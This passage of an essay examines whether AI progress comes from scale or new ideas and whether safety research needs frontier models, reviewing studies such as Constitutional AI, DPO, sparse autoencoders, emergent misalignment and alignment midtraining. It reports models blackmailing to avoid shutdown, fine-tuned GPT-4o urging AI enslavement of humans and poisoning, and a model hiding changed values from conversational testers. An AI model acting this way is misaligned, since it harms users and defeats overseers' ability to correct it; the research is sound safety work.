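GPT-4.5 closed most of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini on the science questions, roughly as Ho and Berg's estimate would suggest, but only about a third of it on the mathematics contest. If GPT-4.5 took ten times GPT-4o's compute, and the log-odds of a right answer kept rising at the same rate, OpenAI would have needed about 27 times GPT-4.5's compute to match o3-mini on the contest. This calculation is crude because OpenAI has never published the compute used for GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. But it suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable answers saved money on science questions and was a new idea for mathematics, where no developer could have afforded a training run large enough to match it. There might not have been enough text for such a run either.

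### An old method, or longer thinking

R1-Zero's update rule is a simplified version of one that OpenAI published in 2017, which partly supports the obvious reply that developers merely applied an old method to a bigger model.

Better data may also deserve much of the credit. Patel interviewed Beren Millidge of Zyphra and two other researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to Zhang's Chinese summary, *How Far Are We from Recursive Self-Improvement?*, Millidge says that adding large amounts of synthetic reasoning text in mid-training already takes a model about 80% of the way to its final level. Reinforcement learning then refines a model that is already good.

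Millidge still thinks reinforcement learning adds something that imitation doesn't. When a model learns by imitation, it has to match every token of an example, including incidental choices of wording. A reward for the right answer carries very little information, but nearly all of it is about whether the reasoning worked. If that is right, more examples would not have fully replaced the reward.

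The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He argued that reasoning models do better mainly because they think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them. Ho and Berg had attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. But they measured the effect of training by switching off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking, and even then its answers were about twice as long as the older model's.

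To separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers, Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it used, drew a line through them, and extended the line back to the length of the older model's answers. The gap between the line and the older model's score at that length is the benefit of training when answer length is held fixed. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

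| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as the older model's answers and cost about 30 times as much. Ord's figures come from a single pair of models, and, like Ho and Berg, he had to assume that one was the starting point for the other. Still, they are good evidence that training alone explains little of the improvement when answer length is held fixed.

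They are weaker evidence that the idea was unimportant. As Ord says, the training taught the model to use such long chains of thought. The older model would probably have gained much less from 30 times as many tokens. So the 82% has the same problem as the 80% in the example of the two budgets, because most of the gain needed both the training and the extra compute.

Ord's concern about cost is separate, and later evidence has weakened it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, through cheaper hardware, competition and better methods. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in cost would be cancelled out in about a year and a half to two years. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that a model may use more tokens because it is doing a bigger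 job. If an earlier model did an hour's work and a new one does a week's work, each for the same small fraction of what a person would be paid for that work, the progress doesn't depend on ever more expensive thinking for the same task.

### Whether scaling is running out

Past gains from scale don't guarantee future ones, and some of the people who did most to create modern AI think that more scaling will not be enough. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, argued this in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his timeline, in which research drove the field from 2012 to 2020, scaling drove it from 2020 to 2025, and research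 would drive it again from 2026.

Progress did not slow down in 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that over ten days in November, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and proofs that settled a major question in algebraic complexity. Systems that do this are hard to describe as poor at generalising, at least in mathematics.

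Sutskever could answer that mathematics is a special case. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that its combined index of benchmark scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, with the change coming roughly when reasoning models arrived. But in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three measures that sped up were mostly about programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. A fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data, so a change would have been hard to detect. If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it is as much evidence for the value of a new method as for that of scale.

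Some of the recent growth was also easier to achieve than further growth will be. Reinforcement learning began with so little compute that, as Ord noted, a developer could increase it 10- or 100-fold before doubling the total cost of training. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Beyond that point, the total cost rises almost in proportion to the compute used for reinforcement learning.

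Sutskever's own company, Safe Superintelligence, doesn't treat research as a replacement for compute. It has raised $7 billion, about $5 billion of it from Nvidia, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). In July 2026 it gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Globes also reported speculation that the company's first model would be able to update its parameters while reading a document. That would differ substantially from current practice, but the reports came from an investor and outside experts, which is weaker evidence than a published result.

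Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is more pessimistic about language models. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on "world models", systems that learn, largely from video, to predict what will happen in the physical world. LeCun has argued for years that models that write one token at a time can't reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens would stay on course about once in 22,000 attempts.

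Reasoning models routinely get the right answer after far more than 10,000 tokens. The argument is wrong because its formula assumes that a model can never recover from an error, whereas models trained with reinforcement learning often correct their mistakes partway through. Success in mathematics is little evidence against LeCun's wider claim that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world. A better test would be whether robots can learn household work as quickly as people do.

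Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is the least certain of the three. In January 2026 he told the newsletter Big Technology that AI with all the cognitive abilities of a person might need "one or two more big breakthroughs", and he mentioned continual learning, better memory, and long-term planning. In CMSWire's version of the interview, when pressed, he leaned towards thinking that existing techniques would not be enough. By April he put the odds at nearly even, according to a Korean transcript, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Agents, Memory and the Future of Science*.

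In October 2026 Hassabis forecast such AI in two to three years, down from three to five. He saw hard problems ahead but no impossible ones, according to *From "Three to Five Years" to "Two to Three Years"* (2026) in The Paper, a Chinese news site. He may still believe breakthroughs are needed but expect people to find them soon. In *What comes after AGI?* (2026), his colleague Tim Genewein lists scaling and "paradigm shifts" as separate routes to more powerful AI.

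The gap these critics mention most is continual learning. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it retains nothing from a conversation unless someone includes the text in its input again. Sutton, whose essay on the importance of compute is a standard text for believers in scaling, now has a company devoted to this problem. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that language models account for about a quarter of intelligence. He argues that the world is too complex to train a model on all of it in advance.

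Engineers may come close to continual learning without solving the problem in principle. O'Neill told Patel that the coding company Cursor checks a new version of its model every five hours and releases it if it has improved. But when a developer makes hundreds of small updates for one customer or task by training on examples, the model begins to lose abilities it had before. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the parameters less, but for the same reason it can't add much new knowledge. Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill nevertheless expected the time between new models to shrink from months to days and eventually hours, and they thought continual learning would then be solved.

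None of this settles whether AI progress needs another big idea. O'Neill compared AI with Moore's law, which looks like a smooth trend but depended on many separate inventions in chip-making, each of which came in time to keep the curve going. The smooth trend in AI also consists partly of new ideas, though people who see it may conclude that none are needed.

### Where the ideas came from

If ideas still matter, it is worth knowing who produces them. Most of the important ones have a history that runs through both universities and companies:

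| Idea | Earlier work | Version that large models adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | University of Montreal, 2014 | Google, 2017 (the Transformer) |
| Mixture of experts | MIT and University of Toronto, 1991 | Google, 2017 |
| Normalisation | Google, 2015 | University of Edinburgh, 2019 (RMSNorm) |
| Byte-pair encoding, for splitting text into tokens | Philip Gage, a programmer, 1994 | University of Edinburgh, 2015 |
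| Memory-saving attention | Nvidia, 2018, and Google, 2021 | Stanford and Buffalo, 2022 (FlashAttention) |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Northeastern University, 1992 | OpenAI, 2024, and DeepSeek, 2025 |

Attention, the mixture of experts and reinforcement learning fit the usual account, in which universities have the ideas and companies make them work at scale. For normalisation and FlashAttention, academics instead improved on work from companies. Google's first normalisation method was for image recognition, and the Edinburgh version is a simpler, related method that suits language models.

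Six well-known examples may not be representative, but Barnett's catalogue is more systematic. Companies developed 29 of the 36 methods in it, and universities developed only 7. This probably understates the universities' contribution, because Barnett credits each method to the paper that introduced it and ignores the work it built on. For example, he credits the Transformer entirely to Google and gives Montreal no credit for its earlier work on attention. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek itself had developed 5 of the 17 methods he lists for DeepSeek-V3.

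Barnett mainly wanted to know how much compute the inventors had used. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned about AI takeover, and was studying whether governments could slow the discovery of better methods by limiting access to chips. For each method, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which one modern chip could do in a little over a day. About half of the 36 methods could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s (a common AI chip). Nine needed almost no training, since their inventors only had to show that a calculation gave the same result faster.

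Developing important ideas has therefore taken little compute compared with training the models that use them, but the amount is growing. For methods that needed significant training, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. Seven of the catalogue's eight methods from 2024 took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, at least 1,600 times as much as the Transformer. At typical efficiency and $2.50 per chip-hour, experiments on that scale cost between $100,000 and $700,000. If the trend continues, a typical method of this kind will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028, which would cost nearly $2 million.

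Most of the academic methods are at the low-compute end of the list, and six of the seven took less than 10^21 FLOP. The exception, a 2024 method for finishing training on high-quality data, came from a large collaboration that included researchers at Apple and the Toyota Research Institute.

These figures leave out much of the cost of invention. Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed the failures. Many methods also needed expensive tests at larger scale, because small tests can miss their benefits. The catalogue covers only pretraining in two families of open models, so it leaves out reasoning training and anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has kept secret.

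However, Barnett measured how much compute researchers used, which may be much more than they needed. Most of them worked in companies with plenty of chips and had little reason to use fewer. He expects they would run smaller experiments, abandon failures sooner, and look for methods that suit smaller systems if they had tighter limits.

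## Whether safety research needs the largest models and the engineers who build them

Researchers invented most of the methods in Barnett's catalogue with far less compute than it takes to train the models that use them. If safety research needs as little compute, people can do it almost anywhere, but if it needs the largest models, most of it has to happen in the companies that build them.

The full argument for the companies has five premises:

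1. Progress in foundation models comes mainly from scale and engineering.
2. Only a few companies can afford the scale and have the engineers.
3. Safety researchers need the same models, compute and engineers.
4. They can't get these outside the companies.
5. The companies will use them to study the right questions.

The argument depends above all on whether safety researchers need the largest models. Only a few companies can build an airliner, but a university can study how cracks spread through an airliner's wings with a strip of the same alloy and a testing machine. Safety researchers might likewise learn what they need from a small model. Outsiders' access to the largest models would then matter much less.

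Safety research could need the largest models even if progress were not mainly engineering. Suppose every advance since 2017 had been an idea from a university, but models began to deceive their testers only at a very large size. Safety researchers would still need very large models to study that deception. Measurements of how much progress came from compute, data or methods therefore help to show who can build a frontier model, but they do not show whether safety researchers need one.

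### The opposite conclusion from the same premise

The view that progress is mainly engineering can also support doing safety research outside the companies. If this view is right, the basic methods are few, slow to change, and mostly public. Llama 2 and Qwen3, released two years apart, have almost the same design. A researcher who finds out how an open model learns an unwanted behavior from its training data has therefore probably learned something about closed models too. If each company instead relied on secret inventions, outside research would soon be out of date, and the case for working inside would be much stronger.

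This argument holds only if safety problems depend more on how developers train a model than on how large it is. Some training methods help large models much more than small ones, and the same could be true of safety methods. The companies also keep much of their post-training secret, so the claim that the methods are public is truer of pretraining.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tried to measure how safety changes with size. He assumed that the burden of holding a model to a fixed safety standard follows a power law:

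B = a × N^α

B is the burden and N is the model's capability, roughly measured by its size. If α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than capability, so a developer who always spends the same share of the budget on safety gets ahead of the burden. That developer falls behind if α is above 1.

In open Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, α, the exponent relating burden to model size, was about −0.05 for truthfulness and 0.48 for the attitudes the models expressed. The largest model is 144 times the size of the smallest, so an exponent of 0.48 means roughly 11 times the burden. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the estimate was 0.89, but the true value could be above or below 1.

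Both of the clearer results look reassuring, but the slopes rose towards 1 among the largest models, so someone who had tested only the smaller ones would have been too optimistic. Canale makes no claim about frontier models. His pilot study shows that outsiders can investigate the effect of model size over a wide range, and that they should be careful about extrapolating beyond it.

### Anthropic's case for frontier access

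Anthropic has argued at length that safety researchers need frontier models, which is also its explanation of why a company worried about AI builds some of the most powerful systems. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons:

- The most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human level, and it would be hard to make progress on them without such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers, and debate, in which models argue against each other.
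- Anthropic is mainly concerned about future models, so it has to know how problems and methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need convincing evidence of it, and that will probably have to come from large models.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, made much the same case to a US Senate forum in December 2023. In his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), he added that "nominal access" to large models was not enough, because Anthropic had to develop its own to do interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

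Good engineers were also scarce. Andy Jones of Anthropic wrote in 2021 that a shortage of them was holding back the company's safety work, and that several other safety organisations had told him the same. GPT-3 had made it possible to run experiments on problems that people could previously only speculate about, but the experiments needed software with hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of code. Jones said that Anthropic had no firm division between researchers and engineers, and pointed out that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were both engineers.

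Kaplan's point about access was much stronger in 2023, when open models were weaker. Geodesic Research, a safety nonprofit in Cambridge, England, now works mostly with Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters. It rates the model as roughly equal to o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Anyone with enough chips can study such a model's internals, fine-tune it, or train it with reinforcement learning.

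If a problem first appears in frontier models, outsiders can usually study it once open models catch up. Their main disadvantage is the delay, which can be serious because a company may release a dangerous model before outsiders can work on a remedy.

Kaplan also described safety research that requires small models. Anthropic planned to train tendencies such as deception into models too weak to be dangerous, and then measure how the tendencies changed with scale.

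According to Jones, every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before taking up AI safety. He told readers they were probably good enough if they could fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library with a few weeks' work, and he didn't claim that they needed to have built frontier models. He listed Redwood Research among the places that wanted such engineers. Geodesic was also looking for people with significant engineering experience in 2026. Large experiments need good engineers, but these engineers can learn a lot of what they need outside frontier model development.

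Anthropic still holds that it must stay near the frontier. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group there, wrote in *The Checklist* (2024) that doing so was "perhaps our top priority" until AI reaches human level, subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding.

However, not all of Anthropic's safety research uses its largest models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced harmful behaviour in Claude. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a mid-sized and a small model from 2025. Anthropic then used the methods on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements. But Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence of how the methods scale. Getting such evidence was one of Anthropic's four reasons for building frontier models, so a company with access to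 these models won't necessarily do the research that requires them.

### The danger of building models in order to study them

A company that builds frontier models to study them may also speed up the development of dangerous ones. Anthropic acknowledged this risk in 2023. It said it had to avoid hastening the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on models far behind the frontier.

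Anthropic mentioned two precautions. It generally didn't publish research that makes models more capable. It also kept the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research, and began to release it only when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. In his Senate statement, Kaplan added a third precaution, a policy of pausing training if Anthropic's safety measures fell behind its models.

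Anthropic said that safety researchers need to study large models because they differ from small ones in sudden and unpredictable ways. Critics thought this unpredictability was a reason to wait, and one replied that if nobody could explain what had changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, researchers should work that out before anyone trained something bigger.

The same critic complained that Anthropic seemed to favour building larger models however hard it assumed alignment to be. Larger models would do little harm if alignment were easy, and Anthropic would need them to prove the danger to the world if alignment were nearly impossible, though it would then be building what it was warning about. An Anthropic researcher had said that the staff took the whole range of possibilities seriously, but gave easier scenarios more attention because work on them was more likely to make a difference.

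Much depends on what would happen without the company. If its competitors would have built equally capable models a few months later, it adds little danger and gives safety researchers something to study. But a strong new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, and its discoveries can spread even if it doesn't publish them. *The Checklist* concedes that many such discoveries fit into a few sentences, which staff will remember when they leave. Both effects are hard to measure, so this disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon.

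The objection is much weaker against a safety researcher who joins a company that would build the model anyway. Edward James Young describes a newer version of the objection, without endorsing or rejecting it. On this view, the bad behaviour of current models is becoming an obstacle to making them more capable, so alignment research that removes the obstacle speeds up development. If that is right, the objection also applies to people outside the companies, including those at Geodesic Research, which designs its methods for the frontier companies to adopt.

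### Five cases

Five well-known pieces of safety research differ a great deal in what they needed:

| Research | Who did it first | First models | At larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI (2022) | Anthropic | Its own, 52 billion parameters | Anthropic used it to train Claude |
| Direct preference optimisation (2023) | Stanford | Up to 6 billion parameters | Meta used it on a model with 405 billion |
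| Sparse autoencoders for language models (2023) | Independent researchers, and Anthropic separately | Under 0.5 billion parameters | Worked on Claude and GPT-4o, with doubts about usefulness |
| Emergent misalignment (2025) | Truthful AI, a nonprofit | GPT-4o and others | Often stronger in larger models |
| Alignment pretraining (2026) | Geodesic Research, with universities and the UK AI Security Institute | Its own, 6.9 billion parameters | Mixed results |

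Constitutional AI replaces most human judgements about harm with a model's own. Developers write a short list of principles. The model answers harmful requests, criticises each answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, the model writes pairs of answers, an AI judge picks the less harmful one in each pair, and reinforcement learning trains the model to give answers like the ones the judge picked.

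Size matters when a model is used as a critic, because a model that can't recognise harm makes a poor one. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that models became much better at identifying harm as their general abilities improved. The trend suggested that models larger than 52 billion parameters would judge as well as those trained on human preferences.

The method has had mixed results on small models. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried it at Stanford on Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 42% of the time, down from 71%, but scores for ordinary conversation fell by 9.8%, and the model sometimes ended its answers by repeating a cheerful goodbye over and over.

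The experiment doesn't really support Zhang's suggestion that only larger models can improve themselves. Zhang did not run a larger model for comparison, and traced the repetition to emojis in the training data, which another model could have removed. The small model also had help from a much stronger one, GPT-4o, which acted as the judge in the second stage. Size alone doesn't explain why, in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), self-criticism worked well for two small models based on Llama but much less well for Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, which often failed to detect the harm.

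Anthropic was therefore probably right that the method needs a fairly capable model. But 52 billion parameters is no longer large, and anyone can now download a model with several times as many.

**Direct preference optimisation** (DPO) needed much less. Developers had usually taught models human preferences in two steps. They trained a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well with it. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed mathematically that the language model's own probabilities could take the place of the reward model. Training then needs only pairs of answers and this loss:

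loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p₁/r₁) − ln(p₂/r₂)])

p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the preferred answer, and r₁ is the probability that a frozen copy of the model from before this training gives to it. p₂ and r₂ are the same quantities for the rejected answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original.

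At the start, the model and its copy agree, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training makes the preferred answer a thousand times more probable and the rejected answer a thousand times less probable. The loss then falls to 0.22. (Changes of this size are less dramatic than they sound, because the probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of hundreds of tokens.)

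The main step in DPO was a derivation, so models with at most 6 billion parameters were enough to test it, and it held up well. Meta used DPO in 2024 to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Outsiders use it too, including Zhang, who trained on 5,000 pairs. But DPO is a general way to make models more useful as well as safer, so its success is only partly a success for safety research.

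**Sparse autoencoders** are a tool for interpretability. A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so watching one unit tells a researcher little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that translates the activity of many units into a longer list of "features", most of which are zero at any moment. If x is the list of activities in one part of the model, the two steps are

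f = ReLU(Wx + b)

y = Vf + c

and training minimises

loss = |x − y|² + λ × (sum of the features f)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. W, V, b and c are numbers that training adjusts. The first part of the loss penalizes errors in reconstructing x, and the second penalizes using many features at once. When few features are active at once, a person can often tell what each one represents.

In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who worked outside the frontier companies, tried this technique on open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Anthropic separately tried it on a one-layer model. A year later Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and others related to deception. This showed that the technique also worked on a much larger model, but only Anthropic could show this for Claude because nobody else had its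 parameters.

It is less clear how useful the features are. In 2025 interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a much simpler method detected harmful requests better than using the features did. They compared the methods on an open model, so they didn't need a frontier model to find this reason to doubt the technique.

**Emergent misalignment** is the best example of an important discovery made outside the companies that build the largest models. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI found it while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws, with nothing to indicate that the code was insecure. When they asked the new model to rate its own alignment, its answer was 40 out of 100, so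 they tried questions on other subjects. Its answers included a claim that AIs should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband feed him muffins containing antifreeze.

Truthful AI's fine-tuned GPT-4o gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions and 5.9% of a larger set. Truthful AI didn't need access to the model's parameters, because OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a service. But it did need a capable model, since the effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo and appeared in GPT-4o mini only when the researchers asked for code.

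Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem on GPT-4o and 12 open models. Only two of the open models became clearly misaligned in both of their training runs, and these were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. This supports Anthropic's view that some problems appear only in large models. It also shows that a university group can study such a problem if the large models are open.

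How much size matters depends on the training data, however. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Imperial College London used bad medical or financial advice instead of bad code, and got malicious answers 40% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a test in which a model with 32 billion parameters showed about 42% misalignment after training on bad medical advice. Outsiders can therefore do much of this work on fairly small models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) presents a benchmark of eight open models, all with 70 billion parameters or fewer. The benchmark leaves out mixtures of experts to keep the comparison clean, so it doesn't include the best model from Meta or Mistral.

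Schreiber and Goldstein also found that stopping training early is a fairly simple remedy for misalignment. The open models had usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so in five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. They couldn't test this on GPT-4o because they had no access to its intermediate versions. Instead, they trained it more gently, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

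Truthful AI could discover the problem without access to GPT-4o's internals, but only OpenAI could trace its cause inside the model. In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and found a feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the feature in an ordinary GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced the misbehaviour. They also found that fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code was enough to undo the damage from insecure code.

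***Alignment Pretraining*** (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests the worry that models may misbehave partly because they have read so much about AI misbehaving. The team trained several models from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. That takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens), roughly 1/22,000 of the training compute for Grok 4. Each run took about 20,000 H100 hours, which would cost about $50,000 at $2.50 an hour.

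The team tested the models on thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Another model, which was also trained on millions of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, chose it 9% of the time. These documents made up about 1% of its training text. The rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on scenarios for which the team had made no such documents. Removing most text about AI from the training data helped less, with a rate of 31% on the first set of scenarios.

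OpenAI then tried the same documents on a bigger model. Its researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of this material, then gave it reasoning training (*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, March 2026). The effect on the original multiple-choice questions was in the same direction but smaller. In more realistic conversations, whether the model had read about good AI or bad AI made no consistent difference. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, neither version differed on average from one that had read none of the documents.

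A result from small models had largely disappeared under more realistic conditions. In its project summary on Manifund, a charitable funding site, Geodesic Research had already listed failure to scale to larger models as one of two likely ways the project could fail.

Anthropic had more success with a related method. Kutasov and colleagues trained a version of Claude on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how it should behave, and on stories about admirable AI characters. In a test where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

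The two companies' results don't necessarily conflict. The companies used different documents, and OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded only skills such as mathematics and coding, while Anthropic's aimed to make the model harmless. Someone would have to swap the documents between the two training processes to find out which difference mattered.

Outsiders have since tested the idea on much larger open models. In *Constitutional Midtraining*, Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) at Oxford and Geodesic trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents based on Anthropic's constitution. The model's rate of blackmail fell by about 18 percentage points, and the reduction persisted after further fine-tuning. But the benefit disappeared after fine-tuning when a user pressured the model or its values conflicted.

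*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026), by researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme and staff, found that such documents can affect which values a model learns from ambiguous examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026), by a team mostly at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, tested how reliable this effect is. The team gave a model the task of choosing ships for trading voyages. They first trained it on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

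When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That fell to 13% when the team replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit. In conversation, both versions endorsed the charter about equally, so a tester who only talked to them would have missed the change.

That experiment used a model with about 110 billion parameters. Baines and colleagues also tried a model with 4 billion parameters, but the documents had no effect on it, so a team limited to that size would have learned very little. They warn that their methods probably differ from what frontier companies do now, and that outsiders can't check this unless the companies publish more.

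### Which questions need which access

Across the five cases, safety researchers clearly didn't always need the largest models. Outsiders started most of this work, often on models that were small even at the time. They did need help from the companies when the question was about a particular closed model, or about whether a method would survive the training that companies actually use. It is therefore more useful to sort safety questions by the access they require than to ask whether safety research as a whole needs frontier models:

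| Access | Questions it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of a closed model | Does the model deceive people, break rules or help with dangerous tasks when someone tests it? | Tests for blackmail |
| A fine-tuning service for a closed model | How can further training by a customer change its behaviour? | Truthful AI's discovery |
| The parameters of open models | Which computations produce a behaviour? Does a training method work, and how does its effect change with size? | DPO, and the work of Baines and colleagues |
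| Enough compute to pretrain small models | How does the text a model reads affect its later behaviour? | Tice and colleagues |
| The parameters and intermediate versions of a closed model | What causes a problem in this particular model, and when in training did it begin? | OpenAI's study of GPT-4o |
| A company's full training process and user data | Does a safety method survive production training? Does the model mislead its real users? | OpenAI's test of alignment midtraining |
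| A more capable model than any yet released | Do new problems appear as models approach or pass human ability? | The first of Anthropic's four reasons |

The rows are only roughly in order, since pretraining many small models can cost more than studying one closed model. Some questions become easier for outsiders to study over time. In 2022, only a few organisations could have tested Constitutional AI on a capable model with 52 billion parameters, but many can now. Questions about the newest models don't become easier, because researchers have to answer them again for each new generation.

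Researchers don't always need a job at a company to study its closed model. The company could let an outside researcher examine the model's parameters, or run an experiment on the researcher's behalf, as OpenAI did in effect when it tested Geodesic's documents. The full training process is harder to share, because it includes the company's most valuable secrets and takes a team of engineers to run. The case for working inside a company is therefore much stronger for research on whether a safety method works in that process than for safety research in general.

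## How companies and universities shape what safety researchers study

The case for doing safety research inside companies also assumes that they will study the right questions. A company with the best models and engineers could still neglect a risk because research on it would be embarrassing or unprofitable. Universities don't sell models, but they have their own incentives, which also influence the questions researchers study.

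### What each group publishes

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared the published work of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six leading American universities. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Most came from OpenAlex, a public database of research, where they searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they collected that company's research from its website, and they did the same for OpenAI.

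To find papers on "safety and reliability", the researchers searched for about two dozen words, including "alignment", "privacy", "bias" and "testing", which cut the sample roughly in half. They then used a small OpenAI model to check from each title and abstract whether the paper belonged. That left 1,178 papers, 795 from universities and 383 from companies, which they used a model to sort into eight subjects. This category is broader than many safety researchers would choose, because it counts a test of whether a chatbot gets its facts right the same as a study of models that deceive their developers.

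The companies wrote mostly about alignment and about testing models before release, while ethics and bias had become almost entirely an academic subject. Strauss and colleagues were more interested in what happens after release, so they ran a separate keyword search for high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance and misinformation. About 4% of company papers and 6% of academic ones matched. These are shares of all the papers on generative AI, not of the 1,178 on safety. The table shows the counts after dividing each paper among its authors' institutions, and the same counts per 1,000 papers, since the universities published more than twice as much:

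| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 | Companies, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and audits | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
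| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For their size, the companies published much less than the universities on medicine, misinformation and finance. They published twice as much on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, perhaps because customers notice these mistakes. Neither group published a paper on addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

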